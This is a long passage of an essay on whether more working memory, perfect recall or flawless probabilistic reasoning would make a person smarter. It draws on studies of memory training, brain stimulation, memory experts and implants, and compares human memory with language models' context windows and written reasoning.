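*Training Working Memory for Two Years* (Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm, 2022) tested whether practicing for longer than a few weeks would raise intelligence, using students who were in ninth grade when the study began. According to a summary on an intelligence-testing forum, the students received 40 hours of paid training. Their working memory scores improved substantially, but their fluid intelligence rose by only 0.08 SDs, which could easily be due to chance.

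### How much can training tell us about doubling?

The negative results are only limited evidence against the thought experiment, because the training barely changed working memory. In studies of adults with active comparison groups, Sala and colleagues found a near-transfer gain of only 0.15 SDs. If the highest estimate of the correlation between working memory and intelligence, 0.85, is entirely causal, that gain should raise fluid intelligence by 0.15 × 0.85 × 15, or 1.9 IQ points. If half of the correlation is causal, the expected gain is about one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero even with 2,729 participants.

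A better test is whether the studies that improved working memory most also improved intelligence most. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found no such relationship. In the 2024 analysis, each extra SD of gain in working memory went with an extra 0.135 SDs of gain in fluid intelligence, but the standard error was 0.228, so the true slope could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. This counts against the theory that working memory causes nearly everything we call reasoning, but leaves room for a moderate effect. Errors in measuring the memory gains would also flatten the slope.

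The memory gains may not even reflect a larger capacity. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon describe a student who practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours and went from about seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to treat groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record mile. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six, because he had learned to form larger chunks only with digits.

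The best performer in the n-back trial did something similar. This person, who reached *n* = 10 while another trainee never got past 4, advised grouping items into threes and picturing each letter inside its square. De Simoni and von Bastian (*Working Memory Updating and Binding Training*, 2018) tested two other kinds of training and concluded that neither had increased working memory capacity or the processes that were supposed to produce transfer. Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues (*Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*) were more hopeful about capacity, because practice on one set of memory tasks improved performance on similar tasks with different material, but it did not improve fluid intelligence.

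Training is therefore a poor way to enlarge working memory, and we can learn little from it about what a larger working memory would do. If the engineer practised the n-back every evening for a month, she would get better at that task without gaining much working memory. Nobody has tested what would happen if an implant let her hold four more chunks in mind.

Working memory is much easier to reduce than to increase. Hagemann and colleagues had 60 people solve hard reasoning puzzles while doing a second task. When the second task occupied the central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention, people solved fewer puzzles, and this interference explained 15% of the variance in their scores. In a follow-up experiment, it explained 40% of the variance in scores on working memory tests.

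This is better evidence of causation than any correlation, because the researchers decided who carried the extra load. By these figures, the interference lowered reasoning by about half as many SDs as it lowered working memory. If gains followed the same ratio as losses, an extra two SDs of working memory would add roughly 15 IQ points, which is within the range that the correlations suggested. This estimate could be too high, because the second task may distract people in ways unrelated to capacity, and because reasoning may require a certain amount of working memory without benefiting from more.

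### Electrical stimulation and stimulants

When people hold something in mind, slow electrical rhythms in the front and side of the brain tend to synchronize, but this synchrony weakens with age. Robert Reinhart and John Nguyen tried to restore it in *Working memory revived in older adults by synchronizing rhythmic brain circuits* (2019). For 25 minutes, they applied a weak alternating current, tuned to each person's rhythm, to the scalps of people in their sixties and seventies. Participants looked at a picture and, a few seconds later, decided whether a second picture was identical or slightly altered. The older people were normally less accurate than people in their twenties, but they caught up during stimulation, and the benefit lasted until the end of the session, at least 50 minutes later.

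Shrey Grover, Reinhart and colleagues followed this with *Long-lasting, dissociable improvements in working memory and long-term memory in older adults with repetitive neuromodulation* (2022), in which 150 people aged 65 to 88 received 20 minutes of real or sham brain stimulation on four consecutive days while they memorised lists of words. Slow stimulation of a region towards the back of the brain improved recall of the last words on each list, which people are thought to hold in working memory. Faster stimulation of a region at the front improved recall of the first words, which depends more on long-term memory. Both improvements lasted at least a month, and people whose thinking was weaker at the start gained most.

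Results with this kind of stimulation vary a good deal. Grover, Reinhart and colleagues combined 102 studies in 2023 and found modest to moderate improvements in cognition on average. A related method that uses steady current looks less promising. Sala and Gobet mention an analysis in which it added little to the effects of working memory training.

Even if the best of these findings hold up, they mostly describe restoring accuracy that older people had lost. Raising a healthy brain above the normal level may be much harder. Better timing between brain regions could also help people retain what they already store without letting them store more. The 40-year-old engineer doesn't have the decline that the stimulation reversed, and has no reason to expect it to make room for a fifth chunk in working memory.

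Students and professionals take stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil in the hope of working faster or for longer. In healthy people, these drugs have at most a small effect on tests of working memory. In *Not so smart? "Smart" drugs increase the level but decrease the quality of cognitive effort* (2023), Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues tested how the drugs affect performance on a harder and more realistic kind of problem.

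Forty healthy adults took each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days, without knowing which they had taken. They then worked on knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Such problems are hard because even 12 items can form 4,096 possible sets. The best set may leave out the most valuable item because it is too heavy. People usually start with a plausible set and improve it by swapping items in and out.

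On the drugs, people worked longer and made more moves, but each move improved the set by less. With methylphenidate, they took about 50% longer than with the placebo. They were no more likely to find the best set, and the sets they chose were worth slightly less on average. People who did better than average on the placebo often did worse than average on a drug.

The drugs seem to have made people try harder without making them search better. This matters for the thought experiment, where extra working memory looks powerful on paper because of the number of possible sets. But the drugs did not enlarge anyone's working memory, so the trial doesn't show whether a person who could hold eight items in mind would choose a better knapsack. It does show that a drug can increase effort while reducing the quality of thinking.

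### Did a chimpanzee have a better working memory than ours?

In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa described Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute who seemed to be a natural example of enhanced working memory. Five numerals appeared briefly in random places on a touchscreen, then white squares covered them. Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. When the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short a time to move one's eyes around the screen, he got about 80% of the trials right, compared with about 40% for university students.

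However, Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people remembered briefly shown numerals as well as Ayumu did after extensive practice. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson also found in 2010 that practised students could match or beat him. The original comparison mostly measured the difference between an expert and beginners.

If Ayumu did have an unusually good memory for brief displays, that would be evidence that such a memory isn't enough for high general intelligence, because he was otherwise an ordinary, if clever, chimpanzee. But the task requires remembering a snapshot and reading it off in a learned order, which involves much less rearranging of ideas than working out why a bridge is cracking. A human with such a memory would also have language and mathematics to use it with.

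### A context window is partly like working memory

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, including the user's question, any attached documents and what the model has written so far. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. In February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of up to a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

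Like working memory, the context window holds whatever the system is using for the current task, and its contents are lost when the task ends unless another program saves them. The model can relate any item in the window to any other through attention, which compares each token's representation with those of all the tokens before it and draws most heavily on the ones with the highest scores. A million tokens make about 500 billion pairs. Human working memory may be small because such comparisons require so much processing, but AI developers have been able to handle much of that processing with more hardware and more efficient programming.

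In other ways, the window is more like a desk covered with papers, because it holds exact text that doesn't fade with time. Each of a person's four chunks, by contrast, can be a rich idea that took years to learn. If tokens were equivalent to chunks, the doubling rule from the 2012 discussion would imply that Gemini's window alone made it unimaginably more intelligent than GPT-3.

A longer window also makes it harder to pick out what matters. The weights that attention gives to all the tokens add up to one. If the only relevant token gets 1,000 times the weight of any other, it receives half of the total among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, but only 0.1% among a million. To keep its half, it would need a million times the weight of each irrelevant token. Models can learn such sharp distinctions, and they run many attention processes in parallel, but the distinctions have to become sharper as the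 text grows. This resembles the theory that people with good working memory are mainly good at ignoring what is irrelevant.

Attention also compares items in pairs. Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky proved in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) that a single small layer of attention can detect two matching items in a long list, but that the layer must grow with the list to detect three items that match only as a group. Real models have many layers and can build up larger combinations step by step. Still, a million-token window does not let a model consider a million things jointly, just as a page of notes does not let a person consider everything on it jointly.

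### Do models use all that text?

Developers used to test long context windows by hiding an odd sentence in a long document and asking about it. Many models did this almost perfectly, but the question usually shared words with the hidden sentence, so a model could succeed by matching them. Ali Modarressi and colleagues removed this shortcut in *NoLiMa* (2025). In one example, the hidden sentence states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to infer the answer from the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

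"NoLiMa: Long-Context Evaluation Beyond Literal Matching" tested 13 language models with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. The models did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the advertised length or less, 11 of the 13 scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The reasoning required was the same at every length, so the decline came from the surrounding text.

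Language models can evidently retrieve information from a long input without being able to reason well with it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), by Yufeng Du and colleagues, examined cases in which models could reproduce all the relevant information word for word. The models' performance on mathematics, question answering and coding still dropped by 14% to 85% as the input grew. It dropped even when the extra material was blank space.

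The models have improved quickly since then. In February 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a test in which a conversation of up to a million tokens contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. Opus 4.6 scored 76%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released less than five months earlier, scored 18.5%. So the difficulties models had with long texts in 2025 were not a fixed limit of the technology. But this test mostly measures finding and copying the right passage, so it can't show how much better a model reasons with a million tokens available.

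### Writing the reasoning down

Language models' reasoning improved more from a change that needed very little extra room for text. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They gave a large model called PaLM school mathematics problems, along with a few examples. The model solved 18% of the problems when the examples contained only the answers, and 57% when they also contained the intermediate steps, which led it to write out steps of its own.

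Each problem was a few sentences long, so the model had plenty of unused space in both cases. Wei and colleagues also tested whether writing more text was enough by itself. They had a model write a row of dots before its answer, about as long as the equation it would have needed. It did no better than when it answered immediately, so the benefit came from the content of the steps.

This is because a language model passes information through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, to produce each token. Working out where five cups end up after 1,000 swaps involves more steps than the model has layers, since each swap acts on the result of the previous one. If the model writes down the arrangement after every swap, each new step becomes easy. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that writing intermediate steps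 lets such models solve problems of this kind at any length. Under a standard assumption in computer science, the models can't do so if they must answer at once.

OpenAI later trained models to make much better use of written steps. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam, while its new reasoning model, o1, solved 74%. GPT-4o's window of 128,000 tokens was already far larger than any of these problems required. The comparison overstates what writing alone can do, because o1 had also learned through trial and error which steps were worth writing. But that training helped only because the model could write down its intermediate results.

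Written reasoning helps with long documents too, though less. In *LongBench v2* (2024), Yushi Bai and colleagues tested models on 503 difficult questions about long texts. The best model that answered directly got 50.1% right, and an early version of o1 got 57.7%. Human experts with search tools and a 15-minute limit got 53.7%. On a harder subset of the NoLiMa questions, o1 was nearly perfect with short texts but fell to about 31% at 32,000 tokens. If a model never finds the relevant sentence, it can't write down what follows from it.

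Du and colleagues found a small improvement when they told the model to copy out the relevant passages before solving the problem. This in effect turned a long text into a short one, as people do when they take notes. The result suggests that a small, well-chosen set of material can be more useful to a reasoner than a large amount of material, even when all of it is available.

The engineer could hope for only some of the gains seen in AI systems. A place to write greatly helps a mind that can think for only a fixed number of steps, but people have had writing for thousands of years and can already think for as long as they like before answering. She could still gain from learning which intermediate results to keep, as the AI systems did, but an implant that added memory slots would not teach her that.

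### Memory scores in *A Definition of AGI*

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to compare AI systems with people one ability at a time. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten broad abilities, taken from a leading psychological theory of how human abilities divide up, and score each out of ten.

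| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Total for all ten abilities | 27 | 57 |

The working memory score covers much more than the context window. Only two of its ten points are for text. The other eight are for holding and manipulating sounds and images and for combining different kinds of material, such as remembering which name goes with which face. Most of the points GPT-5 lost were therefore for things other than text.

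Between the two models, the reasoning score rose from zero to seven, while working memory, as Hendrycks and colleagues measure it, rose by only two points and remained poor. The two abilities are closely linked in people, but at least in this kind of mind, a large gain in reasoning did not require a large gain in working memory. Two models are a very small sample, however, and many things changed between them, including the training that taught GPT-5 to write out its reasoning.

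Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that developers use huge context windows to make up for models' score of zero in long-term storage. A model that can't learn from yesterday's work can reread the record of it today, though this is expensive and models are less accurate with long texts. On this view, much of the growth in context windows has been a substitute for long-term memory, which the engineer already has.

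## What would perfect recall add?

In the second version of the thought experiment, the engineer still has four chunks of working memory, but she can accurately recall, at will, anything she has ever learned or experienced. Nobody has a memory like that. The people who come closest, whom psychologists have studied since 2006, can remember what they did on almost any day of their lives.

### People who remember almost every day

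The first person known to have highly superior autobiographical memory was a woman researchers call AJ. At 34, she wrote to scientists in California about her memory, which she described as "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". Many others came forward after her case became public. In *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (2012), LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues screened 115 people who claimed to have the same ability and examined eleven, including AJ, in detail.

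One quiz gave the eleven people ten random dates since they were 15 and asked, for each date, for the day of the week, a public event from around that time and something they had done themselves. They scored 85% on average, while people of similar age scored 8%. The researchers also checked the eleven people's accounts of occasions such as their first day at university against diaries, photographs and weather records. Ten got every checkable detail right, and the other made one mistake.

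Their scores on ordinary memory tests were closer to everyone else's.

| Test | People with superior memory | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Naming 14 faces (out of 28) | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Recalling a short story | 17.4 | 13.5 |
| Answering questions about a picture (out of 10) | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Repeating digits | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| Repeating digits backwards | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Redrawing an abstract design (out of 30) | 21.1 | 20.7 |
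| Completing word pairs (out of 8) | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The differences on the last four tests could be due to chance, but only nine to eleven people took each test, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Still, these people completed fewer than half of the eight word pairs immediately after hearing them.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory seem to take in a normal amount and lose less of it. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* (LePort, Stark and colleagues, 2016) found that they recall no more events than other people from a week ago, but more from a month, a year or ten years ago. They mostly retain things about themselves. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, 2024), a review of 20 studies, describes an experiment in which a researcher and a participant told each other stories from their lives. Weeks later,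 people with superior memory were very good at recalling their own stories but no better than anyone else at recalling the researcher's. If they read a textbook, they would probably remember which day they read it, but not much more of what it said than other people would.

Talbot and colleagues also report that these people mostly have normal intelligence and are about as good as others at creative and critical thinking. Researchers have found only about a hundred of them, so we can't infer much from the lack of a famous scientist in the group. If one person in 10,000 makes an important discovery, and this kind of memory makes that ten times as likely, we would expect only 0.1 discoverers in a group of a hundred. The ordinary test scores are better evidence, and they suggest that remembering one's life in detail does not improve reasoning.

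Even these memories contain errors. In *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013) showed 20 such people and 38 others photographs of two crimes, then had them read descriptions containing six false details. The people with superior memory later accepted an average of 2.7 false details, and the others accepted 1.9. Four of the 20 also said they had seen footage of the crash of United Flight 93 on September 11, 2001, although no such footage exists. Patihis and colleagues think that everyone rebuilds memories when recalling them. If so, perfect recall would require a different kind of memory, which would be more than a modest enhancement.

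### Shereshevsky and his legend

Solomon Shereshevsky was a Moscow newspaper reporter in the 1920s who never took notes, because he could repeat his instructions from memory. His surprised editor suggested that he see a psychologist. Alexander Luria studied him for about thirty years and made him famous with *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). *Hyper memory, synaesthesia, savants Luria and Borges revisited* (Fornazzari, Leggieri and colleagues, 2018) reports that Shereshevsky could repeat a long list of words or a lengthy equation 12 or 16 years after learning it. Sounds gave him sensations of colour, taste and touch, and he remembered words by mentally arranging them like houses along a street.

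The images also got in his way. He couldn't understand poetry or metaphors, had trouble recognising faces, and said he could understand only what he could visualise. When Luria showed him a table of numbers whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6, he memorised it perfectly without noticing the pattern. His memory didn't bring him a distinguished career either. Mecacci (2013), in *Solomon V. Shereshevsky*, lists his jobs as reporter, broker, vaudeville performer, herbal therapist and probably taxi driver.

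Later research has made him look less superhuman. The writer Reed Johnson, who found Shereshevsky's autobiographical notes, reported in *The New Yorker* in 2017 that he did not have perfect recall. A nephew remembered that he could be forgetful and trained for hours a day before his stage performances. The radio programme Radiolab had to correct its claim that he memorised Dante's *Inferno*, because he learned only the first several stanzas. It also corrected its figure for his speed to 50 numbers in two and a half to three minutes.

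That is slow by modern standards. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) measure such feats in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A random digit carries 3.3 bits, so if the numbers were single digits, Shereshevsky took in about one bit per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Shereshevsky's memories lasted for years, and the champion's may not, but much of Shereshevsky's skill seems to have been the kind people can learn.

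His poor grasp of abstraction is weak evidence that perfect recall would harm the engineer. Fornazzari and colleagues suspect he was autistic, which could explain both his memory for detail and his difficulties with metaphor. He also couldn't stop the images when he wanted to think about something else, whereas the engineer recalls things only when she chooses.

### Training and implants

Chase and Ericsson's student, who learned to repeat 79 digits but only about six letters, started with an ordinary memory. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson recalls that after four sessions the student thought he had reached his limit at eight or nine digits. He reached 20 digits by the 60th session, 40 after about 100, and eventually 82. A second runner who learned his system reached 68.

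Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, explain how this works. The student turned groups of digits into running times and placed the groups in an order he had prepared beforehand, so he always knew where to look for the next one. With practice, both steps became fast enough to keep up with a voice reading one digit per second. He was storing the digits in long-term memory, and the limit of his short-term memory had hardly changed.

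Memory athletes do something similar with the method of loci, in which a person imagines walking a familiar route and leaving a vivid image of each item at a landmark. According to *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance*, some can learn 300 random words in 15 minutes without a mistake. Eleanor Maguire and colleagues tested such people in 2003 and found no exceptional intelligence or unusual brain structure.

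Martin Dresler and colleagues taught the method to beginners in 2017. Before training, participants could recall 26 to 30 words from a list of 72. After six weeks of half-hour sessions, those taught the method could recall 35 more. A group that practised the n-back task instead gained 11 words, and an untrained group gained seven. Four months later, those taught the method could still recall 22 more words than at the start. So about 20 hours of practice can greatly improve memory for lists. The method has been available since ancient Greece and has not produced a class of superhuman thinkers. But it requires effort for each item, and it mostly helps people remember what they have decided to memorise.

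An implant might work without such effort. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues tested one in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories. The patients looked at a picture and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers used a computer model to find which patterns of nerve firing in each patient's hippocampus went with correct answers, then imitated those patterns through the electrodes while the patient looked at new pictures. Performance improved by 37% on this test, and by 35% when patients had to recognise pictures later. A 37% improvement would take someone from 50 correct answers in 100 to about 68.

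In 2024, Brent Roeder and colleagues tested a successor in 14 people. It was meant to strengthen memory for particular categories of picture, such as animals or buildings. Memory changed significantly in 22% of the combinations of patient and category, improving in roughly 15% and worsening in roughly 7%. Among people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, it changed in 38% of cases, with more than four improvements for each decline.

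These devices help a damaged system store a few pictures for a short time, which is far from giving a healthy engineer perfect recall. They also have to learn each patient's own patterns. This fits Bostrom's point, summarised in *SRG 4*, that every brain represents concepts in its own way and has no standard format for loading knowledge from outside.

### Would she be better off forgetting?

Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017) that the purpose of memory is to help an animal make good decisions, and that forgetting helps in two ways. It removes outdated information, such as where food used to be. It also prevents overfitting, in which a learner learns accidental features of past cases along with the general rule and then expects to see them again.

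Suppose the engineer wants to predict how long a bridge bearing will last. Each bearing's lifetime is the typical lifetime for its kind plus or minus some luck, which has variance *v*. If she predicts that the new bearing will last as long as the most similar old one, her expected squared error is 2*v*, because it includes the luck of both bearings. If she averages ten similar bearings, the error falls to 1.1*v*. But if she remembers that one old bearing was also installed on a rainy Tuesday by the same contractor, she may be tempted to rely on that bearing alone, whereas if she had forgotten these details she would have to rely on what the bearings had in common.

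Jorge Luis Borges described an extreme case in "Funes the Memorious" (1942), a story about a young man who remembers everything after a head injury. Funes can reconstruct a whole day from memory, but it takes him a whole day. The narrator suspects that Funes can't really think, because "to think is to forget differences, to generalize, to abstract". Funes resembles Shereshevsky so closely that readers have wondered whether one inspired the other, but Mecacci finds no evidence that Borges and Luria influenced each other.

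Experiments in mice suggest that forgetting can help with new learning. New neurons grow in the adult hippocampus and disturb old memories as they connect to existing cells. Jonathan Epp and colleagues found in 2016 that mice that grew more new neurons after learning a location forgot it more readily and then learned a different one faster.

But forgetting is only one way to avoid overfitting. Statisticians keep all their data and fit a simple model. The engineer likewise needs to remember ten cases to average them, and perfect recall would let her do that. In the mouse's place, she could remember both where the food used to be and that it has moved. Forgetting is useful to a mouse partly because the mouse can't label its memories as out of date.

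Forgetting can also make a learner less accurate. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman showed in 2020 that when many kinds of case are rare, the most accurate learner may have to memorise individual examples, because it will see only one example of some kinds. For example, bridges rarely collapse, so an engineer who remembers the one collapse that began with a particular kind of crack has an advantage over one who remembers only what cracks are usually like.

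People with superior memory don't appear to reason much worse than others. Their critical thinking is normal, although Talbot and colleagues report that they are less tolerant of ambiguity. They can also forget words when told to about as well as anyone, according to *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory*. Total recall might harm someone who couldn't control it, but the engineer can, by definition, control hers.

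### Experts know an enormous number of patterns

Research on expertise gives the best reason to expect a large benefit. After looking at a chess position for five to ten seconds, a master can reconstruct it almost perfectly, while a novice remembers three or four pieces. When William Chase and Herbert Simon placed the pieces at random in 1973, masters did about as badly as everyone else. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows about 50,000 patterns, learned over about a decade of play. Chase and Ericsson describe similar results for bridge, circuit diagrams and computer programs. In one study, the most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a real program but only six lines of a scrambled one.

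*Expert Performance* (Ericsson and Charness, 1994) points out that expert knowledge also gets round the limits of working memory. Ericsson and Walter Kintsch developed this idea in 1995, calling it long-term working memory. If an expert stores information in an organised way and can retrieve it in a second or two, it is nearly as useful to her as information she is holding in mind. Ordinary readers do this too. When researchers interrupt them in the middle of a text, the readers need a few extra seconds to resume but understand the rest just as well.

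Perfect recall might therefore give the engineer some of the benefits of a larger working memory in every subject she has studied. She would never need to look up a formula or reread her notes. But her memory would work like a very fast notebook, because she would still have to bring facts into the four chunks of her working memory to relate them to each other.

Perfect recall could also let someone master more subjects. Suppose an expert needs ten years to learn a field and spends half of that time relearning things she has forgotten. With perfect recall, she would need five years, and could master eight fields in forty years instead of four. She might then notice connections between 28 pairs of fields instead of six. This estimate may be too generous, because a lot of practice goes into learning which patterns matter. A chess player who remembered every game ever played would still soon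 reach a new position, and would have to judge which old games it resembled.

Connections between fields can be valuable. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of researchers didn't cite each other. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients.

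Swanson found the connection by searching databases, so he didn't need an exceptional memory. Software can also help people retain facts by quizzing them at growing intervals. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who uses such a program, estimated in 2018 that remembering one fact for twenty years takes four to seven minutes of review in total. At seven minutes each, 10,000 facts would take about ten minutes a day. Perfect recall would save the engineer that time, but its larger advantage is that she would also remember facts she never thought worth reviewing, which might include the one about fish oil. She would still need some reason to think of fish oil when she met a patient with cold fingers.

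### Why did well-read AI models discover so little?

Language models seemed to offer a test of this idea. In August 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why models that had memorised so much of human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

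One answer is that people don't do this either. The writer Scott Alexander argued on Patel's podcast in April 2025 that we know thousands of related words without noticing the connection until somebody points it out. An English speaker may use "ease" and "disease" for decades before noticing that one contains the other. A mind that knows a million facts has some 500 billion pairs to consider, and nearly all of them are useless. The essayist Gwern Branwen suggested, also in 2025, that models lack anything like daydreaming. People's minds wander between tasks and occasionally hit on a good combination, but a model does nothing until somebody gives it a prompt. He proposed having models combine random pairs of ideas in the background and keep the few that a second model rated as interesting.

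The models' recall was also far from perfect. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. A fact is not much use for making unexpected connections if it can be recalled in only one direction.

Language models did begin to make discoveries when developers added a way to search for answers and check them. In December 2023, Google DeepMind published FunSearch, in which a language model wrote short programs, another program scored them, and the model tried to improve on the best ones. After a very large number of attempts, it found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. The language model was an ordinary one for writing code, and most of what it wrote was worthless.

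By late 2026, models had settled major open problems in mathematics. The biggest change in between was that developers trained models to reason at length by rewarding answers that a computer could check, and let them make many attempts at a hard problem. Models also came to know more, but a February 2025 comparison by OpenAI suggests that knowledge mattered less. GPT-4.5, a very large model without this reasoning training, correctly answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions, compared with 15% for the small reasoning model o3-mini. On a difficult mathematics exam, GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems and o3-mini solved 87%.

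Research needs more background knowledge than an exam does, and recall has contributed to some of the successes. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that it had found existing papers with solutions he hadn't known about. The search was useful, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself. In February of that year, a Google system for generating scientific hypotheses had come closer to what Patel asked for. José Penadés and his colleagues had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and had not yet published their explanation. The system proposed the same one in two days. Penadés later said that the parts of the explanation had all been published in different places, and that the system had put them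 together.

Reasoning therefore explains most of the change, because the models had broad knowledge for years before they made important discoveries. The engineer, by contrast, can already reason and check her work but lacks their broad knowledge. The models' early failures show that recall achieves little without reasoning, and their later successes suggest that the two together may achieve a great deal. Nobody has tested how well the same models would do at research if they knew only as much as one person.

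She would also have far less to recall than a large language model. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in information at the human limit for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire less than four gigabytes. They put the brain's storage capacity at up to 50,000 gigabytes, so a perfect memory would be limited mainly by how fast she could fill it. If she read for two hours a day and finished a book every ten hours, she would read about 2,900 books in forty years. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on roughly as much text as 110 million books contain.

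## What would better probabilistic reasoning add?

In the third version of the thought experiment, the engineer weighs evidence without error. She still has four chunks of working memory and still forgets most of what she reads, but she draws the right conclusion from whatever she has in mind. This looks like the easiest of the three enhancements because it needs no extra storage. Some improvement is indeed easy, since less than an hour of teaching has made people measurably better at predicting world events, but perfect reasoning may be impossible for any brain or computer.

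### A positive test for a rare disease

Bayes's rule specifies how far new evidence should change a belief. In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly comes back positive in 5% of healthy people. They asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, if nothing else is known about that person. The most common answer was 95%. Only 11 of the 60 gave the right answer, which is about 2%.

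The easiest way to see this is to imagine 1,000 people taking the test. One of them has the disease and tests positive, assuming the test never misses a case. Of the 999 healthy people, 5%, or about 50, also test positive. So only one of the 51 people with a positive result is ill. Bayes's rule does the same calculation with probabilities:

P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) / P(positive) = (1 × 0.001) / 0.051 ≈ 0.02

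The rule is simpler with odds. Before the test, the odds of illness are 1 to 999. A positive result is 20 times as likely in an ill person as in a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds by 20, giving 20 to 999. If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, another positive result would multiply the odds by 20 again and raise the probability of illness to 29%.

People who answer 95% have ignored the base rate, which is how common the disease is. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017) cites older studies in which statisticians, doctors and nurses all neglected base rates. But when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave the Harvard problem to students in 1996, 12% got it right in its original form and 76% did when it described numbers of people instead of percentages. Much of this error therefore disappears when the problem is reworded, and the engineer could learn to do that without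 an implant.

### How to score a forecaster

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for her other forecasts, she is perfectly calibrated. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, she could achieve this just by saying "30%" every morning, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

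The Brier score measures overall accuracy. The scorer takes the difference between the probability given to each outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't), squares the differences and adds them up. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst score. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

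The forecaster who says "30%" every morning averages 0.42. A colleague who says "80%" on a third of the days and "5%" on the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated, averages 0.17. The whole difference comes from resolution, the ability to tell the days when something will happen from the days when it won't. Correcting the engineer's overconfidence would improve her calibration, but to improve her resolution she would have to notice or know something that bears on the question.

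### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began a tournament in which five university teams predicted political and economic events, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria in three months or whether North Korea would test a nuclear device. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them.

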